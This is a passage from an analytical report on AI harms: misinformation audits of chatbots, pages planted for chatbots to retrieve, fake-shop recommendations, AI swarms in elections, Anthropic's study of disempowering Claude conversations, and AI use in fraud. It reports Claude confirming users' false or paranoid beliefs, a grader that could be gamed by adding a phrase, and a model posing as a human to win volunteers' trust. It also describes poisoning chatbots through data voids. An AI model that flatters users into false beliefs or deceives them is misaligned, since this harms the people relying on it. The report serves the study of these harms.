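The measured change also depends on which months are compared. In June 2025 the chatbots either repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40% of the time (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a combined share of 25% for July, with false claims alone at 20%. In August, when the chatbots answered every question, both figures were 35%. Comparing July's 20% with the 18% of August 2024 would have shown almost no change. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a false claim rate of just over 28% for January 2026. That audit used ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would have added ten points.

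### Why the error rates differ

The audits asked different questions and counted different things as failures, so their percentages can't be ranked or averaged.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Neutral and leading questions about state propaganda | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Questions about ten false claims in the news | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
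| EBU, published October 2025 | Questions about news and current affairs | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| EBU, same answers | The same | A major inaccuracy | 20% |

Wording is one reason for the differences. NewsGuard's regular audits have included neutral questions, leading questions, and requests written as a propagandist might write them. A chatbot that fails a misuse test by writing a false article on request might still give a correct answer to an ordinary user who asks whether the story is true. Language also matters. NPR describes a study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and NPR's own audit was entirely in English.

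Scoring also has a large effect, as the two EBU figures show, and a looser or stricter test can change which problems an audit detects. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which lends conspiracy theories some legitimacy. A scorer who checked only the facts would pass those answers.

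The timing of the question may matter most. NPR's falsehoods were up to seven months old, whereas the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asks chatbots about claims while they are spreading, when a reliable account may not yet exist. In February 2026 it began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before it published its own articles on them, and in five months it identified 39 major errors. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown.

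Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an interface for software developers, which isn't how most people use the models. Google added that the models available there were out of date and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection about old models is reasonable, but Google's retest on its website is less convincing because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when the website could draw on existing fact-checks.

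### How a falsehood gets into an answer

A language model without a search tool writes whatever its training makes likely, which can include a plausible figure that no source contains. Most public chatbots now also search the web. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries and copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages. The answer can be false because the model invented something or because it repeated a false claim from a page.

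AI tools still make up some claims. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. But most of those claims lacked a citation, and the researchers classed only a small fraction as fabricated.

Misinformation often comes from websites that look respectable. In 2024, NewsGuard found chatbots repeating stories from a Russian network of 167 websites, some with names such as the "Boston Times". Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots have also confused long-established publications with Russian imitations. They don't reliably avoid open propaganda either. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots serving content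 from Russian state outlets under European sanctions. However, in NPR's audit, AI answers largely cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots were passing on a problem that already existed on the web.

The risk is greater in what is known as a data void, where reliable pages are scarce. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools were wrong more often when there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Full Fact's trial suggests that publishing a reliable source can help. After Full Fact published its article on the aeroplane picture, every model that had called the picture real corrected itself, and in other cases models changed their answers and cited the fact-check. Other errors remained, and Grok replaced one mistake about New York's mayor,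 Zohran Mamdani, with the claim that he wasn't the mayor. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that nobody had debunked, so the models might have made some of the corrections anyway.

Anyone who understands data voids can try to fill one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes how an advertising firm, with money from the Israeli government, set up a website in the name of a fake American think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 "reports" within two days. Hardly any human would read that much, and *The Guardian* described the site as an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The word count is evidence of the firm's effort, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot took up the arguments.

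Small tests suggest that planted information can get into chatbots' answers. The marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results, and six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). The newest model tested, Claude Fable 5, consistently left the company out and explained that it couldn't verify the company. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, five AI tools favored a planted article about a made-up brand over the brand's own FAQ. Both firms stand to gain if brands worry about AI search. Fractl also supplied the search results itself, so it didn't test whether a search engine would find the fake page. Getting a fake page into search results is probably easy for obscure subjects and hard for ones that thousands of newspapers cover.

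### Fake shops in shopping answers

*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by the company Podqi. The questions covered about 151 brands and included where to buy a brand's products and what its regional websites were. Podqi collected 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). It counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

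Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about 9% of all answers contained a risky site and about 5% recommended one. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, so the other two chatbots must have warned almost no one.

Chatbots gave more of these answers about smaller brands and regional websites. A data void would explain both patterns. Suppose a small shoe company sells to Canada from its main website, and a customer asks a chatbot for its Canadian site. No such site exists, but companies rarely publish pages saying so. A fraudster who registers a domain that adds "Canada" to the company's name may own the only page that seems to answer the question. The chatbot then gives the customer a fraudulent site that it retrieved rather than invented.

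Android Authority reports that after Russell & Bromley stopped being an independent retailer, fraudsters built copies of its site, and ChatGPT showed cloned shops to people looking for well-known brands.

Podqi has a commercial interest in a high count because it sells brands a service that finds counterfeits and fake sites and automates their removal (Comcast, *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion*). It has also raised $3.2 million from investors, according to Axios (2025). Its definition of a risky site is broad, covering both shops that send a poor imitation of a handbag and shops that steal card details, which do more damage.

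Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower figure from a narrower test. Netcraft asked four chatbots for the login pages of large banks and retail brands, and 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained a malicious link. Big brands have prominent official pages, which leaves attackers less of an information gap to exploit. Commercial interest doesn't explain the difference, since Netcraft also sells protection against online fraud.

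Neither percentage shows that AI has amplified fraud, because scammers also get fake shops into ordinary search results. A fair test would require asking a search engine the same questions, as NPR did. Even at the same error rate, a chatbot might be more dangerous, because a buyer who sees ten links has to compare them but may see no need to when given a confident recommendation.

### AI-made falsehoods in circulation

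Falsehoods made with AI also reach people who never use a chatbot. There is much better evidence on how many of these falsehoods exist than on how many people see them, and very little on whether they change anyone's mind.

*Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Bentzen, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites figures from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers. In August 2025, 10% of the network's fact-checking articles concerned the use of AI, after a record increase over the summer. This is far more than the roughly 1% of flagged social media content mentioned earlier. The figures could both be right, because fact-checkers choose what to write about and a convincing fake video makes a good subject. The share of articles also doesn't reflect how many people saw each fake.

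Platforms can count AI misinformation more systematically. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during that year's major elections. This figure depends on fact-checkers recognising AI content, and it is a share of items, not views. Meta also has a reason to play down the problem.

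In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and articles. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models. On a scale from one to six that measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, none scored above two. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI detected on its own systems, so it would not include a propagandist who ran a freely available model on private computers.

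### What happened in elections

Studies of the 2024 elections mostly found less AI deception than people had feared. Bentzen notes that "cheap fakes", made with conventional editing tools, were still more common than deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. Lawfare cites several analyses of the American election in which most falsehoods came from old methods such as misleading headlines and crude video edits. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

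The best-known counterexample is from Slovakia, where fake audio of an opposition leader circulated shortly before the 2023 election. In it, he seemed to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. His party came second, but whether the recording affected the result can't be determined, and the voters who heard it may never have been willing to support him.

Bentzen cites a survey in which 31% of Europeans believed that AI had influenced their voting. This doesn't settle whether it did, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some may have been thinking of the algorithms that choose which social media posts they see. The same survey found that 40% worried about the misuse of AI in elections. That worry can do harm, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as a fake.

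A more automated propaganda campaign targeted the Moldovan election of September 2025. Researchers found dozens of TikTok accounts that published almost nothing but AI-generated content. The accounts were linked to a Russian network and claimed, among other things, that the European Union was attacking the Orthodox religion. The pro-European governing party kept its majority, which shows that a large quantity of AI propaganda need not decide an election. The result is weak evidence that the campaign failed, since the party might have won by more without it.

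NewsGuard tested whether chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, when answering questions related to the American midterms of November 2026. Its analysts, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), asked seven chatbots 168 questions about candidates and issues that 12 of these sites had covered. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

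The figure would be lower for the questions voters ask, because NewsGuard picked subjects that the sites had covered. A partisan site can also be accurate. These sites were the only ones cited in the text of 7.7% of answers, so in most cases the chatbot had also used other sources. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts attributed this mainly to how often the left-leaning sites publish, which would mean that publishing more wins more citations. The audit didn't measure how many voters saw such answers or whether any voted differently because of them.

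### Does cheaper production matter?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, 2023) gives the sceptical explanation for these modest results, which is that misinformation was never scarce. Anyone who wanted to read that vaccines are poison could already find more articles than they had time for. Extra articles compete for the same attention, so doubling the number of articles might barely change how many people read one. In the formula for expected harm, an attempt on someone's beliefs occurs only when that person sees a post.

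Demand for misinformation is also limited. A small minority of people consume most of it, largely because it fits what they already think, and they already have plenty. Most other people get their news from familiar sources and are wary of unfamiliar ones. More realistic fakes may add little, since a real photograph with a false caption can be just as effective with people who want to believe it. Personalised messages are also a weaker threat than they sound, as the persuasion experiments showed.

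Misinformation is also limited by distribution. A falsehood needs a popular account, a celebrity or a favourable algorithm to reach many people, and a text generator provides none of these. Bentzen describes a Russia-aligned operation that impersonated more than 80 organisations in early 2025. Some of its videos made false claims about USAID, the American aid agency, and political figures in the United States repeated them as evidence that the agency misspent its money. Their followings gave the videos an audience the operation couldn't have reached on its own. Bentzen also cites research finding that people were still the main drivers of misinformation.

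AI can now produce the accounts that spread misinformation as well as the articles. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, describes coordinated groups of AI agents, each with a lasting identity, a memory and its own style. These agents could join a community, learn what its members care about and adjust their messages to the response. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they pasted the same text many times, and convincing ones needed a lot of human labour. If AI makes that labour cheaper, part of the cost of spreading misinformation will fall too.

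Such a swarm could influence people without winning arguments, because people reasonably treat agreement among independent strangers as evidence. Someone planning a trip should probably believe five drivers who post that a bridge is closed. But if one program wrote all five posts, she is counting a single unreliable report five times. A swarm could also make a fringe opinion look like the majority view in her town. She might then keep her disagreement to herself, which would make the false consensus look more real.

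The evidence so far favours the sceptics on elections. Shares of AI content have been low, influence operations have had few followers, and hidden persuasion barely moved opinions in the eight-week trial. Schroeder and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, and the Moldovan accounts are a crude version of it, but evidence is lacking that such accounts changed many people's minds. A swarm still has to get past the platforms' defences and attract real readers, or its members will mostly talk to one another. But much of the sceptics' evidence comes from 2024, when AI agents were far less capable of running an account for months without supervision. A successful swarm would also be hard to detect, so it would tend to be missing from the counts.

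The sceptical argument is weaker for pages planted for chatbots to use in their answers. The chatbot delivers such a page to people who have asked a sincere question, so the page needs neither followers nor readers who already want misinformation. Text that is easy to produce can also fill a data void before anyone has written an accurate page. NPR's results suggest that chatbots usually avoid repeating falsehoods on subjects that journalists and fact-checkers cover, even when a government is behind them. Chatbots have less information to draw on for more obscure questions, such as a request for the Canadian website of a small shoe company.

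## What records of real conversations show

Researchers need transcripts of real conversations to learn how often people like Margaret ask for reassurance when they need a warning, and how often a chatbot reassures them. Audits can't show this. Chatbot companies hold the transcripts, and outsiders rarely see them. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the company was partly evaluating its own product.

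### How software rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the transcripts and saw only statistics and summaries of many similar conversations. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on a person's autonomy, such as most coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales.

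Three of the scales follow the definition of situational disempowerment:

- **Distortion of beliefs.** Claude confirms something false, makes something up, or claims certainty about what it can't know. Telling a man that a woman "definitely wants" him counts, because it presents a guess about her feelings as a fact.
- **Distortion of value judgements.** The user leaves questions of right and wrong to Claude, which might pronounce a boyfriend toxic without asking what she wants from the relationship.
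- **Distortion of actions.** The user has Claude make personal decisions, or write personal messages to send as they are.

These scales measure only the potential for disempowerment. The other four cover "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. These factors are the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, reliance on Claude to get through the day, and authority projection, which means treating Claude as a superior whose word is final.

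Anthropic published these approximate rates.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distortion of value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distortion of actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
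| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates of severe distortion depend partly on how "severe" is defined for each kind. A single invented fact can be enough for a conversation to count as severe distortion of beliefs, while distortion of actions counts as severe only if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. Few people do that in one conversation, which may be why distortion of actions is the most common of the three kinds at the lower levels and the least common at the severe level.

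Conversations that scored higher on an amplifying factor were also more likely to score moderate or severe for distortion. This pattern is consistent with vulnerable or attached people being at greater risk. But the same model rated each transcript on every scale, so an alarming conversation may simply have scored high on all of them.

### False alarms among rare cases

Even a low rate can mean many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean that about 77,000 of them had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

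Rare cases are also easy to overcount. Suppose one million conversations include 769 severe cases, or 1 in 1,300. A classifier that finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,231 conversations would add about 999 false cases, so more than half of the conversations it flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point about its own figures by comparing them to a medical test. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

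The Claude study can't have had quite this problem, because its figure of 1 in 1,300 already includes any false alarms. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged at most 0.077% of conversations as severe for beliefs. But a false alarm rate of just 0.04% would mean that about half of the severe cases weren't real.

The validation that Sharma and colleagues report can't rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The model matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement on a subjective task, but the paper gives no false alarm rate for severe cases, and 50 conversations are far too few to estimate one. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 non-severe conversations, researchers would need to test it on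 about 3,000 of them without a single false alarm.

The scale for authority projection certainly produced some false alarms. It was meant to catch users who called Claude "Master", but it also flagged users who made Claude call them that. This may help explain why, oddly, severe cases outnumber moderate ones on that scale. Some cases were also missed. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

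Most disagreements with the human rater were between neighbouring levels, so the combined rate of moderate and severe cases is more reliable than the severe rate alone. For beliefs, the combined rate is about 1 in 200. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating any of their rates as precise.

### Where the risk is concentrated

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for work. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion. The share was roughly 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5% for health and for society and culture.

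ChatGPT's users do much less programming than Claude's. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which coding makes up 4.6% of requests and practical advice 28.1%. This suggests that Claude's overall rates would understate ChatGPT's, but the gap may be smaller than the coding figures imply. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document leaked to *The New York Times* that puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of those about relationships and other interpersonal problems. That is roughly 7% of all conversations, compared with somewhat under 8% of Claude's in which relationships and lifestyle came up. The categories don't match exactly, and the two chatbots may answer the same question differently. OpenAI's researchers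 reportedly warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

### Validation, scripts and regret

When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user. It rarely invented facts outright. More often it was precise without justification, as when it forecast that a former partner would give in within seven to ten days. The distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. In the worst cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or the government were conspiring against them, and Claude treated a technical glitch or a coincidence as proof. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. This pattern resembles the loop between a user and a sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, but the conversations don't show how the same people would have fared with an impartial chatbot.

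Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier. People kept returning with new decisions, and Claude judged their partners or wrote messages for them to send. Some of its romantic scripts specified which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying.

Anthropic stresses that users are not passive victims of manipulation here, since they ask for these answers and seldom push back. This is a fair description of someone who asks for a script. It fits less well when someone asks whether she is being followed, because she has asked for the truth and may get a false answer that she never agreed to.

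Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs that the user had adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), and that the user had done something they came to regret or disown in 0.018% (about 270). Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, even when they had lost money or a relationship by acting on it.

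Users' regret about messages they sent is some of the best evidence in the study, because it is their own judgment. But people also regret messages that said exactly what they meant if the reply is unkind. Users whose messages were well received have less reason to come back and say so.

Most of what happens after a conversation doesn't appear in the transcript. In Margaret's case, the transcript would contain the suitor's pitch and the chatbot's congratulations, but not the £14,000 or the fact that she had stopped calling her brother. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actual harm as probably too low. That is reasonable for users who never report what happened, but false alarms could inflate the figures, and the team checked the classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of examples. They also studied each conversation separately, so they would miss dependence that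 grew over months of chats that each seemed unremarkable.

### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

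The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the release can't explain all of it. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Vulnerability also rose, which might mean users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

The people who give ratings may also have changed. If better models produce less broken code, fewer programmers have a reason to click thumbs down, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The trend could then rise without any change in ordinary use. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer of 2025 but fell again by the end of the period. The upward trend is a reason to keep measuring, but weak evidence that Claude became more harmful.

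### What ratings reward

In the same data, users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief.

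This matters because developers can use ratings like these to train models. Asking users to rate conversations a week later might capture some of their regret about messages they had sent. It would reveal much less about false beliefs, since a person who still believes that her colleagues are spying on her has no reason to lower her rating.

The high ratings may also reflect a reasonable wish to defer. A man who has agonised for days over a letter of condolence might ask Claude to write it, send it unchanged and feel relieved. The classifier might label this as handing over a personal action, but he may be right to think the job was done well. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and point out that children defer to parents and that some adults choose to give others authority over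 them.

The study's numbers give this reading some support. It found moderate or severe potential for distorting actions in 13,172 conversations, but signs of actual harm in only about 2% as many. For beliefs, the corresponding figure is about 10%. Many of the remaining users may have been content with what they delegated, or may have had regrets they never mentioned. The argument from deference is also weaker for beliefs, because someone who trusts an adviser's judgement still expects the adviser's facts to be true.

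The ratings are also limited because each one applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Potentially disempowering conversations are popular among people who give ratings, but the ratings don't show whether the disempowering part is what they like.

To get closer to training itself, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test worked as follows:

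1. Claude wrote 3,600 invented conversations that ended with an invitation to disempower the user, such as a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do. The team kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each.
3. Another Claude model marked which replies supported disempowerment.
4. The preference model picked its favourite from a small group of replies, then from larger and larger groups. A larger group gives it more influence over the outcome, which imitates stronger training.

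The share of disempowering replies barely changed as the groups grew, so the preference model seems to have neither rewarded nor penalised them much. This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but training with this preference model would probably not remove the problem.

Sharma and colleagues propose preference models that account for how users fare in the long term. This would also require a better grader than the one in this test, which sometimes graded identical advice differently depending on whether the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

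### Distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The estimates are shares of weekly users and of messages, so they can't be compared directly with Claude's rates per conversation. For example, a person who has thirty ordinary chats and one about suicide in a week counts fully toward the share of users, although only one of the 31 conversations was about suicide.

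| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes suicidal thoughts and indirect hints. Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives no new rates but reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rates from October still held, 0.15% of users would be about 1.35 million people a week.

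These numbers provide a lot of information about who talks to ChatGPT but very little about how it affects them. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and those in distress may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help with their mental health from it, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress. One would therefore expect a high rate of distress among users even if chatbots did no harm, or did some good.

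OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced ChatGPT replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It didn't say how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so it is impossible to tell how many remained. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of replies met the standards, up from 77%. When clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure the quality of the replies, not whether users recovered.

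Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a sample of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. In those that involved coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice, a language model compared the mood of the user's first three messages with that of the last three. On average, the mood was slightly better at the end, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. People who checked how the software had sorted 100 conversations by type agreed with it 84% of the time.

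This is mild evidence against the fear that such conversations usually make people feel worse. But people often seek support when they are at a low point, so some would have felt better anyway. The software also measured only the emotion expressed in the words. It was instructed to rate the sentence "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. A user whose delusion Claude had just confirmed might also sound happy at the end of the conversation and be rated as positive.

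Surveys of users can supply some of what transcripts leave out. In the four-week trial described earlier, OpenAI and MIT asked participants about loneliness and dependence. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents that trial together with a report on emotional use of ChatGPT. But outsiders still depend on the companies for records of ordinary use. A company that publishes nothing can't be compared with the others, and one with alarming figures has the least reason to publish them. This gap is serious for companion apps, which differed widely in how they replied to a user's goodbye. Sharma and colleagues have released the instructions they gave the rating model, so any company could run the same study on its own transcripts.

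### Harms that people report on Reddit

People also describe their experiences with AI in public posts, which researchers can read without a company's permission. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), an 18-month study that ended in June 2026, drew on 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe a harm from AI or a worry about one. It then grouped the complaints into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an expert's list. The computing cost about $3,500, so others could afford to repeat the analysis regularly.

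Nearly half of the posts (45%) expressed frustration, often about small annoyances, and 14% concerned psychological distress. A post could belong to several categories. Among the distress posts, 40,959 described anxiety about AI and its effects on society or work, 19,100 described addiction or dependence, 8,477 described grief over a lost AI companion, and 5,393 described severe crises such as self-harm or delusions. Fraud and impersonation were the subject of 16,076 posts, and deepfakes and similar fakes were the subject of 14,929.

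Two researchers checked 50 of the posts the filter had kept and judged that only 70% described an AI harm. They also checked 50 posts it had rejected and found one that described a harm. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 100,000 such posts in total. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and well educated, so the counts can't show how common a harm is among the public.

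A more basic problem is that people complain only about harms they notice. Only 2,087 of the Reddit posts are about political disinformation, compared with 28,238 about factual errors by chatbots. Propaganda may be rarer, but people who have fallen for it also don't post about it. Most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief would be missing from such a count too.

Posts also reflect sudden changes quickly. Those about grief for an AI companion jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller jumps followed changes at Character.ai, including new restrictions on users under 18. Given the timing, withdrawing or changing the chatbots probably caused much of this grief. The timing doesn't show whether the same people would have been better off without a companion. They also described different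 losses. One mourned a companion of six months, while another wrote that he or she had never wanted an "AI friend" and simply missed the old model's tone.

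## Crime reports on fraud and sexual exploitation with AI

In the United States, victims of fraud can file a complaint with the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes the centre's first annual count of AI-related complaints. It lists 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

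A complaint counts as AI-related if the information reported contains "a reference to artificial intelligence", even if there is no evidence that the offender used AI. The table shows how often complaints about different crimes met this definition.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
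| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

The FBI assigns each complaint to a single type of crime, but its breakdown of AI-related cases by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million in losses. Another 8,900 or so complaints are missing, so the shares for individual crimes may be too low.

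The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly double the average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because so many AI-related complaints concern investments, where people lose the most. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss was about $145,000 for those that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Even this proportionally smaller gap doesn't show that AI helps fraudsters take more from each victim, since people who lose more may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

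The FBI gives figures on AI-related complaints for only two age groups. People aged 60 or over filed 3,143, or 14% of all AI-related complaints, and lost $352 million, or 39% of the losses. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, less often than complainants in general, which may be because they encountered it less or were less likely to recognise it. People aged 17 or under filed 355 AI-related complaints and lost $126,391.

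### What AI changes in a scam

Investment scams involving cryptocurrency cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other fraud. The FBI attributes them largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. Workers message strangers, pick out those who seem wealthy, lonely and trusting, and spend weeks befriending them. Senior staff then take over and persuade the victim to invest. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did the messaging and befriending.

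All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. It translated messages, adjusted their tone to suit an invented character, and drafted replies from the chat history. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to look like the character. A few operations were testing a system in which one worker used a language model to talk to several victims at once.

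AI can also help choose and research targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an AI tool gathered public information about people and wrote them emails much faster than researchers could by hand.

Gressel and colleagues found no operation that used AI to run an entire scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and that managers trusted only their best people with the final stage. The researchers expect falling prices to remove the cost obstacle. Automation would also mean fewer compounds for police to raid.

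### Comparisons with human fraudsters

To test whether a model can win trust as well as a person, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange text messages with two partners for a week. One partner was a human with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The volunteers didn't know that the other was a language model posing as a human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the humans with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the model and sent it most of their messages.

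The sample is small. The model recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that a real scam worker has, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending a stranger £14,000. Still, a model that only matched a trained human would be useful to criminals. Messages that befriend someone look like ordinary kindness until the scammer asks for money, and the safety filters the researchers tried flagged none of the romance-scam conversations.

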